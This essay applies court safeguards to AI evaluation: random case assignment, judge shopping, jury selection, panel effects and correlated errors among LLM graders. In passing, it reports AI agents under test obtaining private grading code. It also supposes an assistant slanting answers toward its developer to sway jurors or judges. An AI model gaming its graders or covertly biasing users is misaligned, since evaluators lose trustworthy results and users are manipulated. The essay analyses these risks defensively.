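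Evaluators face the same risk when they use a developer's model to write or grade the tests for its successor. Self-preference bias could skew the results, and the model being tested might gain access to the grading materials. The SEC's clerks breached the separation between investigators and adjudicators by accident, whereas the OpenAI agents that obtained private grading code were themselves being tested. An evaluator that stores its answer keys on the developer's network relies on the developer to protect them from the developer's own model.

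## Random case assignment and selection by lot

Rules on recusal and separation remove some people from a case but usually leave several others who could decide it. A party allowed to choose among them would choose whoever favoured it most. Many courts therefore choose at random.

A random draw may pick a judge from a standing bench, a small group of professionals whose names and past rulings are public, or jurors from the population. Both kinds of draw stop a party from choosing who decides its case and make it harder to influence those people in advance. A bench is still easier to influence than a jury pool, because a party can study all twelve judges of a federal district for years but cannot get to know every voter in a city.

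Marcondes, Peixoto and Stern (2018), in *Assessing randomness in case assignment*, call assignment by lot a "firewall" between the parties and the court. They compare it to randomization in a clinical trial. If patients could choose their treatment, the wealthy and well informed would get the one they wanted, and they might have recovered anyway. A coin flip breaks the link between the treatment a patient wants and the one the patient gets, and drawing a judge by lot breaks the same link for litigants.

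### The Athenian draw

According to Marcondes and colleagues, Athens selected about 6,000 jurors from roughly 30,000 qualified citizens and drew juries of 501 from them. Especially important cases could have juries of up to 2,501.

In the fifth century BC, Athens assigned each juror to one court for the whole year, so a litigant could work out who would hear the case. The *Constitution of the Athenians*, written in Aristotle's school in the late fourth century, names Anytus as the first man to bribe a jury. He was on trial for losing the fort at Pylos in 409 BC, and the jury acquitted him.

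By the time of that account, Athens drew its juries on the morning of the trial. Each juror had a ticket with his name on it. Officials slotted the tickets in rows and columns into a stone slab, the *kleroterion*, then released black and white dice one at a time from a tube at its side. Each die applied to one row. Everyone in the row served that day if the die was white and went home if it was black. A second draw sent each chosen juror to a particular courtroom, and a third assigned the presiding magistrates.

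The jurors voted by secret ballot on the day they were drawn, so anyone who wanted to bribe them after the draw had only a few hours, and they were in court for those hours.

### Modern juries

American federal courts draw the names of potential jurors from voter lists, and often from lists of licensed drivers too, and summon those people to the courthouse. The judge and lawyers then question them. The judge dismisses anyone who seems unable to be fair, and each side can strike others without giving a reason. In most felony trials the prosecution has six of these strikes and the defence ten. England abolished the defence's unexplained strikes in 1988.

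Strikes let a lawyer remove jurors but not choose them. They still weaken the protection of random selection, because a party that can predict votes better than its opponent will be better at removing jurors who would vote against it.

A modern trial can last for weeks after the jury is drawn. The lawyers usually know the jurors' names, and anyone in the courtroom can see their faces, so the court has to rely on other measures, such as hiding jurors' names or isolating them.

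### How courts draw a judge

American court clerks once assigned cases using a deck of index cards, each with a judge's name, a practice described in *Random Assignment of Federal Judges Is Important to Retain Public Confidence*, a 2025 article from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee. The clerk shuffled the deck and pulled the top card for each new case. Every judge's name appeared several times, so the same judge could get two cases in a row. Software now makes the random draw. According to the article, the draw is meant to stop lawyers from picking judges and to keep judges from picking cases that interest them too much.

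The federal court in Manhattan required clerks to make the draw "in public view", and lawyers could ask to watch, according to *Random Case Assignment*.

Litigants have no right to random case assignment. Macfarlane's *Constitutional Case Assignment* (2024) reviewed hundreds of local rules and orders from three federal districts and found many exceptions to it. Semi-retired judges can choose the kinds of case they hear. Courts often send prisoners' petitions to designated judges, and they commonly assign a new case to the judge who already has a related one.

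These exceptions change the other judges' odds of being drawn. In June 2023 federal prosecutors in Florida charged Donald Trump with illegally keeping classified documents. The case went to Judge Aileen Cannon, who had ruled for him in an earlier dispute over the same documents. The court's clerk said some semi-retired judges had probably reached their quotas for the year, which left fewer names in the draw. That could have happened without anyone arranging it, but a litigant who tracked the quotas could have estimated the odds before filing.

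### Single-judge divisions and the 2024 policy

Many federal districts split their territory into divisions and assign each case within the division where the plaintiff files it. Some divisions have only one judge, so a plaintiff can choose the judge by choosing the courthouse, which lawyers call judge shopping. Since 2019 Judge Matthew Kacsmaryk has been the only judge in Amarillo, Texas. Conservative groups filed several challenges to federal policy there, including one in which he suspended approval of the abortion pill mifepristone.

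Patent owners did the same in Waco, Texas, where the only judge, Alan Albright, was a former patent litigator with a reputation for favouring them. In July 2022 the district began spreading Waco's new patent cases among all twelve of its judges. *Do Judicial Assignments Matter?* (Ganglmair, Helmers and Love, 2024) compares filings before and after the change. Albright's share of new cases fell from 100 to 11 percent, and filings in Waco fell from 76 a month to about 22. The study excludes cases related to ones already before a judge, because those were not assigned at random. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include technology companies that patent owners often sue, helped fund two of the three researchers.

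The 71 percent fall suggests that most of these plaintiffs had filed there to get Albright as their judge. Random assignment also let the researchers compare his cases with similar ones before his colleagues. His had earlier trial dates, and defendants in them were less likely to ask him to throw out a patent or pause the case. Most of the earlier plaintiffs stopped filing in the district. They could still sue in other districts, so the reform may have moved some of the judge shopping elsewhere.

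In March 2024 the Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, tried to extend this approach. Its policy, described in U.S. Courts' *Conference Acts to Promote Random Case Assignment* (2024), is that a lawsuit seeking to block or compel state or federal action should go to a judge drawn at random from the whole district. The Conference reasoned that having a courthouse nearby matters less when the ruling will affect a whole state or the whole country.

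Within days, the Judicial Conference softened the policy. Its *Guidance for Civil Case Assignment in District Courts* suggests drawing judges from the whole district for all cases or for certain types, or sharing a single judge's cases with other divisions. But the guidance is not binding, and it acknowledges each court's legal discretion over assignment. The Northern District of Texas, which includes Amarillo, declined to change anything. A law professor quoted in Daily Journal's *Texas judges reject US courts anti judge shopping guidelines* noted that Republican presidents had appointed 10 of the district's 11 active judges. Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Drops Push to Curb Judge Shopping After GOP Backlash* reports that the judiciary gave up its campaign after congressional Republicans objected.

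Critics objected to the policy on legal and political grounds. A federal statute leaves the division of work to each court's own rules, and National Review pointed out that it gives the Judicial Conference no power over them. The magazine also argued that the policy would make a real difference only in Texas, Louisiana and perhaps a few other states. Random assignment changes little in parts of California or New York, where most judges lean the same way politically.

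The second point is correct, but choosing a bench gives a plaintiff less control than choosing a judge, because a plaintiff who files in a friendly district can still draw the one unfriendly judge. The Brennan Center, a think tank that favours reform, compares choosing a bench to a prosecutor striking some jurors from a random pool, and choosing a judge to a prosecutor putting people on the jury.

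Daniel and Alex Klerman find that the 2024 policy has not curbed forum shopping or judge shopping, though they describe the evidence as limited. They studied lawsuits over the Biden and Trump administrations' immigration policies. Plaintiffs on both sides chose friendly courts, but only conservative plaintiffs chose individual judges, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Klerman & Klerman on Forum Shopping and Judge Shopping* (2026). The Klermans recommend drawing judges from the whole country for cases of national importance.

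The federal court in northern Texas still assigns cases by division. In September 2026, KERA News' *Fort Worth-based Chief Judge Reed O'Connor can heavily influence some federal policy* reported that the Justice Department, too, was increasingly filing there, and that nearly all of its cases went to O'Connor. A Senate Republican has since proposed a bill to curb judge shopping, but court observers doubt it would make much difference, according to Law360's *GOP Bill To Curb Judge Shopping May Have Limited Effect*.

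### Timing a bankruptcy filing

A random draw can still be predictable. If a clerk shuffles ten cards, each with a different judge's name, and deals them all before reshuffling, a lawyer who has seen nine of the names knows the tenth and can time a filing to get that judge.

When an American files for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, the court is supposed to assign a trustee at random, usually a private lawyer who audits the person's finances and sells any assets that can be sold. *Manipulating Random Assignment* found that lawyers in Chicago and parts of New York timed their filings to get some trustees and avoid others, so trustees in the same court had substantially different kinds of case. Cases filed by people without lawyers showed no such imbalance. These people are the poorest filers, and the study finds that they bear most of the burden of other filers' manipulation.

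Los Angeles had less of this, which the study attributes to running the draw differently. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Central District of California, which covers Los Angeles, has instructions titled *Judge/Trustee Assignment* that tell filers to open the case first and run the draw later the same day, so anyone who dislikes the result has already filed. The instructions also say that cases opened together are more likely to get the same trustee, so even this draw does not treat every case separately.

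Judge assignment in large corporate bankruptcies has a similar problem. When researchers asked every US bankruptcy court how it assigned cases, only one reported a non-random method, according to the Harvard Law School Bankruptcy Roundtable (2022). Yet the research it summarises found that hedge funds' lending decisions predicted which judge a company would get between 2010 and 2020. Kristoph Kleiner, the finance professor behind that finding, told the Kelley School of Business that sophisticated lawyers and investors "routinely exploit this predictability".

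Credit Slips' *What's Going on with New Jersey Chapter 11 Case Assignments?* (2026) shows that one of the New Jersey bankruptcy court's nine judges has received about half of its large cases since 2018. The post's author, who had filed a brief on the subject in a pending case, had no explanation. The court assigns cases partly by geography, and holidays and conflicts disrupt any rotation, but neither seems enough to produce a share that large.

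Courts also have a reason to tolerate this, because big cases bring prestige and work. In the 1990s, the chief bankruptcy judge in Delaware told companies before they filed which judge they would get, according to Daily Journal's *Who rules big case bankruptcy*. Houston later sent all its large cases to a panel of two judges. Bloomberg Tax's *Texas Bankruptcy Court Sticks to Judge Practice Others Banished* reports that when courts in Virginia and New York began drawing judges from a larger group, law firms became less keen on those courts.

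*Judge Shopping in Chapter 11 Bankruptcy* (Levitin, 2023) describes how creditors' lawyers hold back arguments that might annoy judges, because they expect to face the same few judges again. The favoured judge then hears a weaker case from creditors, even though nobody has approached the judge.

### A lottery nobody can check

At Brazil's Supreme Court, software draws the justice who will act as rapporteur and guide the case towards judgment. According to Peixoto (2026), in *Saiba como é feito sorteio no STF que define o relator*, the court receives about 328 new cases a day, and justices with large backlogs are less likely to be drawn. The court's president takes no part in the ordinary draw, and a case related to an existing one goes to the justice already handling the existing case.

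The software does not check for personal ties before drawing a judge. On 21 September 2026 it drew Justice Alexandre de Moraes for a case that involved his wife. He withdrew that evening, and the court drew again. A lottery protects against parties choosing their judge, but it can still assign a judge with a conflict of interest, so courts also need recusal rules.

The court has had more trouble convincing people that the draw is honest. *A Fair, Traceable, Auditable and Participatory Randomization Tool for Legal Systems* (Silva, Simplicio and colleagues, 2020) reports that the court had repeatedly refused to release the program's code, citing legal exceptions for secrecy. There were doubts within the court too. When it drew a rapporteur for the huge Lava Jato corruption investigation, its president, Cármen Lúcia, personally watched staff enter the data. She had promised an outside audit,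 but IHU Unisinos (2018) reported that it had not taken place.

Marcondes and colleagues tried to test the draw from outside, using about 625,000 cases assigned between 2008 and 2017. They estimated each justice's chance of getting the next case if all had received equal shares in the past. In 13 of the 14 types of case they studied, the chances differed by more than luck would explain, though none was above 30 percent. But the data did not show which cases had skipped the draw because they were related to earlier ones. Those cases could account for the differences, so the researchers could not tell whether the draw was biased. Such statistics also cannot establish whether the court drew fairly in a particular case, which is what a losing party wants to know.

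Silva and colleagues propose a draw that anyone can check without seeing the software. For example, the court could number ten eligible justices from 0 to 9, and the prosecutor, the defence lawyer and the court would each help make the draw.

1. Each of the three secretly picks a number from 0 to 9 and a long random code to go with it.
2. Each runs the number and the code through a hash function, a formula whose output is practically impossible to reverse, and publishes the signed result. Nobody can now change their number without everyone noticing. Without the long code, a rival could hash all ten possible numbers and see which one matched.
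3. Once all three results are public, each reveals the number and code, and the others check them.
4. They add up the numbers and divide by ten, and the remainder identifies the justice. If the numbers are 7, 4 and 8, the total is 19 and the remainder is 9.

If even one of the three picks at random, every justice has the same chance of being selected, even if the other two collude. The court can give a justice with fewer cases a higher chance by entering that name more than once. The last step is vulnerable because whoever reveals their pick last can work out the result first and might refuse to continue. The signatures would at least show who refused, and the court could penalise them.

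An honest draw also doesn't help if parties can avoid it. In October 2026 Brazil's Supreme Court changed its rules because people could file new requests inside existing cases, which went straight to the justice in charge. Alcântara (2026), in *Fachin cria regra para evitar direcionamento de petições a ministros do STF*, reports that court staff and the court's president must now approve such requests when they come from people outside the case or go beyond the original dispute. Unrelated requests become new cases, which normally go into the draw. The change closes one route around the lottery but gives the court's president some discretion over which justice hears a case.

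### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Waco study shows that random assignment changes where people sue. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that it can also change what auditors report.

Gujarat requires many factories to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution. The factory used to choose and pay the auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator to test an alternative in a study of 473 factories, published in 2013. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent other engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

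Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of factories broke the limit for particulates, when 59 percent did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and the factories responded by polluting less.

The researchers changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from random assignment. Random assignment and pooled payment also depend on each other. A factory that pays its randomly assigned auditor can still strike a deal with them after the assignment, and auditors paid from a pool will still compete to be lenient if factories choose them.

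A similar scheme for AI developers would face a shortage of auditors, because few organisations can test the most advanced models. If only three qualify, a developer has a one-in-three chance of drawing the auditor it prefers, and it will meet all three again within a few years. Central payment and repeat measurements would then probably help more than choosing auditors by lot.

### Why draw the judge and not the verdict?

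Samaha, in *Randomization in adjudication*, asks why judges accept a lottery for assigning cases when deciding a case by coin flip is serious misconduct. Judges differ in ability and ideology, so in some cases the draw determines who wins. Random assignment therefore partly randomises outcomes too, though less openly than a coin flip.

Samaha accepts that this happens and defends the practice on three other grounds. Good judges are scarce and cannot be divided among all litigants, so a lottery is a fair way to share them out. A draw also gives each appointed judge a similar share of the work, which roughly respects the mix of judges that elected politicians chose. Finally, it creates a natural experiment by giving judges similar cases, which researchers need in order to compare them. The Waco researchers relied on this when they compared Albright with his colleagues.

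Insulation gives another answer to his question. A coin toss is perfectly insulated because bribes, threats and flattery cannot affect it, but evidence cannot affect it either. Chance is therefore a good way to choose the judge, since that choice should not depend on anything the parties want, but a bad way to reach a verdict, which should depend on the evidence.

Samaha's point about differences between judges also implies that a lottery is more worthwhile the more the judges differ, because a party would gain more by choosing one. If the judges all think alike, the lottery removes almost no advantage.

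### Acting before the draw and after it

A party that must act before the draw does not know who will decide. It can try to change the odds, as the bankruptcy lawyers did, or to influence everyone who might be chosen. If it can act after the draw, it can concentrate its effort on those chosen.

Suppose an Athenian jury of 501 is drawn from a pool of 6,000, and each juror is equally likely to vote either way, independently of the others. The defendant needs 251 votes. If he knows who the jurors are and bribes 50 of them, he needs 201 votes from the remaining 451. Those jurors will give him 225.5 votes on average, with a standard deviation of about 10.6, so he will fall short about once in a hundred trials.

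If the city waits until the morning of the trial to draw jurors, a briber has to bribe people before knowing who will serve, and only about one in twelve will. To get 50 bribed jurors on average, he must bribe about 600 people.

| What the defendant does | When | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 50% |
| Bribes 50 known jurors | After the draw | 99% |
| Bribes 50 people in the pool | Before the draw | 57% |
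| Bribes 600 people in the pool | Before the draw | 99% |
| Raises everyone's chance of voting for him from 50% to 55% | Before the draw | 99% |

Paying twelve times as many bribes costs more, but the risk of exposure is the greater deterrent. If each person the briber approaches has a 1 percent chance of reporting him, his chance of going unreported falls from 60 percent with 50 approaches to about one in 400 with 600.

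Selection by lot fails in the last row of the table, where a party makes everyone in the pool slightly more favourable. The party does not need to know who will serve, and nobody has a bribe to report. Even raising each juror's chance of voting for the defendant from 50 to 52 percent would give the defendant about an 81 percent chance of winning. With a single judge, a shift from 50 to 55 percent raises the chance of winning by only five points. A large jury is therefore much harder to bribe than a judge but more sensitive to a small change in public opinion, at least while jurors decide separately.

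Human litigants can rarely sway the whole population from which jurors are drawn. Companies advertise before trials, but everyone can see the advertisements, and the other side can answer them. A widely used AI assistant could sway that population without a campaign, by describing its developer slightly too favourably whenever the subject came up. If the third of working-age Americans who use generative AI all relied on the same assistant, it would have to raise their chance of favouring the developer by 15 percentage points to raise the average across the jury pool by five. An effect that large is implausible from a passing remark, but less so from a system that people consult every day. Lawyers could ask potential jurors which assistant they use, but excluding every user would remove a third of the pool and make the jury unrepresentative of the public.

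AI agents can work faster than people in the time between the draw and the decision. The Athenian draw worked because a few hours were too short to identify 501 men and make them offers. If a human investigator needs two hours to research a juror, researching a jury that size takes about 1,000 hours. If an AI agent needs ten minutes, 501 agents working at once can finish in ten minutes. They would still have to reach the jurors, so keeping jurors in court without their phones would preserve much of the protection. Speed matters less for an American judge, who may have a case for two years, because a human party already has plenty of time to study the judge. After the draw, that judge's protection comes almost entirely from other rules, such as the ban on private contact.

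A court can also shorten the gap by keeping the result of the draw secret for longer. Algorand, a digital currency system designed by the cryptographer Silvio Micali, takes this furthest. It uses small committees, chosen by lottery, to approve transactions. Each member learns privately, through a calculation on their own computer, that they have been chosen. They reveal this only in the message containing their vote, when it is too late to bribe them. Jurors could not do the same in an ordinary courtroom, because they have to sit and hear the evidence. A panel that reviewed written evidence remotely, or a set of automated graders, could come close.

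Speed also helps a party before the draw. An AI system could watch a court's assignments every day and find patterns that took the Chicago and New York lawyers years of practice to learn. It could also file the same lawsuit repeatedly and drop the copies assigned to unfavourable judges. If one judge in twelve is favourable, twelve filings give about a 65 percent chance of drawing that judge at least once. Courts can stop this by sending a refiled case back to the judge who first had it, and they can keep parties from finding patterns by making each draw independent of the last.

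Automated graders are easier to draw at random than people, because a developer can keep many of them ready and choose one only after the tested model has finished its answer, so the model cannot tailor the answer to a particular grader. But the model can still learn what all the graders reward, so random selection works better with graders from several model families, just as it works better on a court whose judges disagree.

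## Panels of several judges

A fair draw can still pick a careless judge or one whom a party has already won over. Courts limit the damage by giving important decisions to several people. Panels of three judges decide most appeals in the US federal courts, and a jury in a serious criminal trial usually has twelve members.

Using several judges helps for two reasons. Two judges who read the evidence correctly can outvote one who misreads it, and a party that wants to influence the decision has to win over a majority instead of one person. Both benefits shrink if the judges' votes depend on one another.

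### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet worked out the first benefit in 1785. His theorem applies to a group voting between two answers, one of which is right. It assumes that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong (competence) and that one voter's mistake does not make another's more likely (independence). If both conditions hold, a larger group makes fewer mistakes, and a very large one makes almost none.

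Suppose three judges each decide wrongly 20 percent of the time. If they err independently, all three are wrong in 0.8 percent of cases (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) and exactly two are wrong in 9.6 percent (3 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8). The majority therefore errs 10.4 percent of the time, about half as often as a single judge.

Now suppose the judges sometimes rely on the same source, such as one expert's report, and when they do, they are either all right or all wrong. If this happens in half their cases, the majority errs 15.2 percent of the time. If it always happens, the majority errs 20 percent of the time, and the panel is no more accurate than a single judge.

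| How often the judges share one source of error | 3 judges | 9 judges | A very large panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 10.4% | 2.0% | Almost 0% |
| Half the time | 15.2% | 11.0% | 10% |
| Always | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Extra judges remove the errors that members make separately but not the ones they share, so the middle row never falls below 10 percent.

Competence is just as important. If each judge is wrong 60 percent of the time, a majority of three independent judges is wrong 64.8 percent of the time, and a larger panel is wrong even more often.

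### How colleagues change a judge's vote

A panel effect is a change in a judge's vote caused by who else sits on the panel. Federal appeals courts assign judges to panels more or less at random, so researchers can compare how similar judges vote alongside different colleagues.

In *Environmental Regulation, Ideology, and the D.C. Circuit*, Revesz (1997) studied the appeals court in Washington that hears most challenges to federal environmental rules. A judge's vote depended more on the party of the presidents who had appointed the other two judges on the panel than on the party of the president who had appointed that judge. When industry challenged a rule, panels with a Republican majority ruled against the agency more than half the time, compared with less than 15 percent of the time for panels with a Democratic majority.

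*Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals* (Sunstein, Schkade and Ellman, 2004) examined 4,958 decisions and 14,874 votes, mostly on politically contested subjects. A vote counted as liberal if, for example, it favoured a worker who alleged discrimination. Democratic appointees cast liberal votes 51 percent of the time and Republican appointees 38 percent, a gap of 13 points. Appointees of either party were 14 points more likely to cast a liberal vote when sitting with two Democratic appointees than with two Republican ones. All-Republican panels reached a liberal result in 34 percent of cases and all-Democratic panels in 61 percent.

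In sex discrimination cases, Democratic appointees voted for the plaintiff 75 percent of the time on all-Democratic panels, but only 42 percent of the time when they sat with two Republican appointees. Republican appointees who sat with two Democratic appointees also voted for the plaintiff 42 percent of the time.

Panel effects did not appear in every area of law. In abortion and death penalty cases, appointees of the two parties voted differently, but their colleagues made little difference to their votes. In criminal appeals, neither the appointing party nor colleagues made a difference. The study leaves out unpublished decisions, which tend to be easy cases, so the average effect across all appeals is probably smaller than the reported one.

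Boyd, Epstein and Martin (2010), in *Untangling the Causal Effects of Sex on Judging*, asked whether male judges vote differently when a woman is on the panel. They matched men on mixed panels with similar men on all-male panels in 13 areas of law. In sex discrimination cases, men were 12 to 14 percentage points more likely to vote for the plaintiff if a woman sat with them. The researchers found no such effect in the other 12 areas, which included sexual harassment and abortion.

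### Persuasion, avoiding dissent or fear of exposure

Judges might change their votes because a colleague convinces them, because dissenting is not worth the trouble, or because a colleague could expose a bad ruling. These explanations predict different patterns.

| Explanation | What happens on the panel | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | A colleague supplies an argument or knowledge that the others lack | The effect appears where the colleague knows more, and the others keep the new view on later panels |
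| Avoiding dissent | An outnumbered judge privately disagrees but signs the majority's opinion | The outnumbered judge returns to the old pattern with new colleagues, and dissents more when dissent takes less work |
| Fear of exposure | The majority holds back because a colleague could dissent and alert a higher court | The majority moves, mainly where the law is clear and review is likely |

Judges may vote with their colleagues to avoid dissenting, since a dissent takes time to write, can annoy colleagues and rarely changes the result. This explanation also fits the abortion and death penalty cases, where judges may care enough to dissent anyway. But it cannot easily explain why panels of three Democratic appointees reach more liberal results than panels with two, since two are already a majority. Sunstein and colleagues think like-minded judges hear mostly arguments for the side they already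 favour and become more confident. Juries seem to do something similar. Those inclined to award punitive damages typically settle on significantly more than their median member wanted before the discussion.

Boyd and colleagues favour persuasion as the explanation. They think women have relevant professional experience of sex discrimination that male colleagues find credible, which would explain why the effect appeared in only one area. Avoiding dissent could produce some of the effect, but only when the two men disagree with each other and the woman's vote leaves one of them alone. Avoiding dissent should therefore move the men by less than the difference between her views and theirs. The men moved by 12 to 14 points, while women's own votes differed from men's by only about 10. This comparison is not decisive, because women who avoid dissent would also hide some of their disagreement. Panels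 with two women and one man would have been a better test, but there were too few.

The best evidence for exposure comes from a study by Cross and Tiller that Sunstein and colleagues describe. At the time, the law required judges to accept a government agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. In cases where Republican appointees might be expected to dislike the agency's reading, all-Republican panels accepted it 33 percent of the time, while panels with two Republican appointees and one Democrat accepted it 62 percent of the time. The lone Democrat could not outvote the others but could point out that they were ignoring precedent. Pointing this out might have embarrassed them or simply reminded them of the rule, so this study does not fully separate exposure from persuasion either.

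### When one influenced judge carries the others

A panel gives the most protection when the evidence is strongly against the party that has won over one of the judges. Suppose one of three judges will vote for a party whatever the evidence, and each of the other two has a 20 percent chance of favouring that party. The party then wins 36 percent of the time, whereas it would always win if the first judge sat alone.

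The last column of this table adds a panel effect of 12 points, the low end of the range that Boyd and colleagues found.

| Chance that each uninfluenced judge favours the party | Party wins with no judge captured | With one captured, whose colleagues ignore that judge | With one captured, who moves each colleague by 12 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 36% | 54% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 86% |

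In the first row, a captured judge who can influence colleagues turns a case the party would probably lose into one it would probably win. If panel effects come mainly from persuasion, such influence is most likely in technical cases, where one member seems to understand the subject and the others have no firm views. The effects of economics training appear to have spread between federal judges in this way. A judge who has learned about AI from a developer's engineers could pass on the developer's view of the technology without intending to help the developer.

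A potential dissenter can limit this. Congress tried to guarantee one at agencies such as the FTC and the SEC by barring any party from holding more than a bare majority of seats. But the rule does not require the president to fill the remaining seats. President Trump dismissed Slaughter and Bedoya, both Democrats, leaving the FTC with only Republican commissioners.

### Panels of AI graders

AI developers have borrowed the idea of a jury to grade models' output. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) proposed using a panel of small models from different families instead of one large model. Across six datasets, the panel graded better, showed less bias towards its members' own output and cost less than a seventh as much.

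*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used such a jury because evaluating ten models' answers on 300 patient records required more than 10,000 scores, too many for doctors to give. Models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored each answer separately, and the researchers averaged the scores. The three models agreed so closely that using the median instead made little difference. Because they could have shared the same mistakes, the researchers also compared the jury's scores with 300 from expert panels. The jury agreed with the panels fairly well but was consistently stricter.

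Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much agreement between models is worth. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair of sentences, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct. A standard formula then converts the nine votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

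effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of graders and r is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. With nine graders and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more graders could never raise that above about 2.6.

The panel of nine models was right 72.0 percent of the time, and its best member 71.8 percent. Nine independent graders with the same error rates would have been right about 94 percent of the time. On a second dataset, the best member was right 84.2 percent of the time and the panel 77.7 percent, though nobody could have identified that member without knowing the answers. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, whereas independent graders who all agreed would have been wrong about 0.02 percent of the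 time.

Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But the result was similar on a separate test with fixed answers, where nine votes were worth 1.99. It also held for sentences on which at least 80 percent of people agreed, where nine votes were worth 2.67.

Using models from different companies did not solve the problem. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most similar errors of any two models. Keeping only the best model from each family reduced the panel's worth to 1.93 votes, because the best models tended to fail on the same hard questions. Kohli estimated that ten people labelling the same sentences were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes.

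A much larger panel barely helps. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 models were worth only 1.97 to 2.23 votes by a similar measure. Other measures, which give credit for disagreeing in different ways, value the panel at up to 6.5 votes.

One likely reason models make the same mistakes is that developers train them on much of the same text. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, looked for signs of this in 18 models from six families. Models that answer correctly will agree anyway, so the researchers counted shared failures on easy questions and cases in which two models picked the same wrong option. Both were more common than the difficulty of the questions could explain. Graders that shared more failures with other models also tended to approve more wrong answers.

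Developers can reduce the problem by choosing graders that make different mistakes. Li and colleagues replaced up to two members of small panels and raised one measure of diversity by 25 to 56 percent. The panels became slightly more accurate, even though the new models were weaker than those they replaced. Kuai and colleagues gave less weight to graders whose failures overlapped and gained 3.5 points of accuracy over a simple majority vote. But the stable weighting methods that Kohli tried closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel and independent graders.

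A developer can also require unanimity. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) studies juries that accept AI-written database code only if every grader approves it. If three independent graders each pass faulty code 20 percent of the time, all three will pass it only 0.8 percent of the time. If a shared source of error makes them all reach the same verdict half the time, that rises to 10.4 percent. A unanimous jury can therefore be far less safe than it would be if its graders were independent. Requiring unanimity also rejects more good code, since any grader can block it.

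### Graders that favour their own family

A panel that bars a model from grading its own answers can still include other models from its family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this in *Who Judges Matters*, using four families of freely downloadable models. Graders from each family compared answers from every pair of families, in both orders, but never graded their own answers.

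Awuni and colleagues took one family's answers at a time and compared how graders from that family and from other families treated them. Answers from Alibaba's Qwen models received 62.0 percent support from Qwen graders and 54.4 percent from the others. Answers from the Yi models, made by the Chinese company 01.AI, received 49.7 percent from Yi graders and 42.1 percent from the others. Both families were therefore biased by 7.6 points, and the average across all four families was 6.7. Testing whether a grader supports its own family more than others would again confuse bias with merit. By that test, the Qwen graders had a bias of 16 points and the Yi graders had almost none.

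The graders' preference for models from their own family did not shrink when the researchers adjusted for human judgments of quality. Much of it may come from familiarity, because those models' wording was easier for the graders to predict. Adjusting for this predictability reduced the measured link between family and support by 61 percent, though that does not prove that familiarity caused the link. The models date from 2024, so newer ones may differ.

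Changing which model families were on the panel changed the outcome of 18.5 percent of comparisons, either by changing the winner or by turning a win into a tie or a tie into a win. If each family on the panel has one judge, the judges' preferences for their own families roughly cancel out among those families, but a model from any other family has no judge from its own. With four judges, these results suggest that such a model would lose about one percentage point against a model whose family is on the panel. That is about the usual gap between adjacent models in the top ten of AlpacaEval, a ranking of AI models.

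### A party that can reach every member

Panels only partly pass the fast test. AI agents could research and approach every member at once, as they could with a jury, so a larger panel adds little to their work. But it does make them more likely to be discovered, because any member might report the approach or mention it to a colleague.

Against a persuasive party, a panel helps only while its members remain competent and independent. Suppose a misleading argument raises each judge's error rate from 20 to 30 percent. If three judges err independently, their majority errs 21.6 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for a single judge. If the argument raises each judge's error rate to 60 percent, the panel does worse than a single judge. The judges' errors are also unlikely to be independent, because they all hear the same argument and are likely to make the same mistake.

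Panels fail the ubiquitous test if all their members use the same AI assistant. One slanted answer can then reach every judge, so the developer doesn't need to win over a majority. If three judges follow the assistant in half of their cases and it errs as often as they do, the majority errs 15.2 percent of the time, as in the earlier example. If the assistant favours its developer, the panel will err more often in cases against that developer.

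Giving each judge an assistant from a different company would remove the direct tie to one developer for most of the panel. It might not restore independence, since Claude and Gemini had the most similar errors of any pair that Kohli tested. At least two of the three judges would have to reach a view without AI, preferably in writing before they talked to the third. Otherwise, two judges who shared an assistant could outvote the one who worked without AI.

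## Anonymous judges and jurors

A party that wants to bribe or threaten the members of a panel first has to find out who they are, and anonymity is meant to prevent that. Most other protections rely on the party fearing punishment, so governments have mainly hidden judges' identities from people whom ordinary penalties do not deter, such as drug traffickers and insurgents. But anonymity also withholds judges' names from people with legitimate reasons to want them, especially the defendant.

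### Faceless courts in Colombia and Peru

Colombian drug traffickers murdered many judges in the 1980s. In 1990 the government created special courts whose "faceless" judges kept their identities secret. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that these courts had a conviction rate of up to 70 percent, compared with less than 10 percent in ordinary courts.

That gap does not show that the verdicts were better. Judges who no longer feared revenge may have convicted guilty people they would once have let go, but they may also have accepted weaker evidence because nobody could criticise them by name. The cases differed too, since most of the early defendants were middlemen and contract killers. The secrecy was also unreliable. In September 1992 gunmen in Medellín killed Myriam Rocío Vélez, a faceless judge who had handled a murder case against the trafficker Pablo Escobar.

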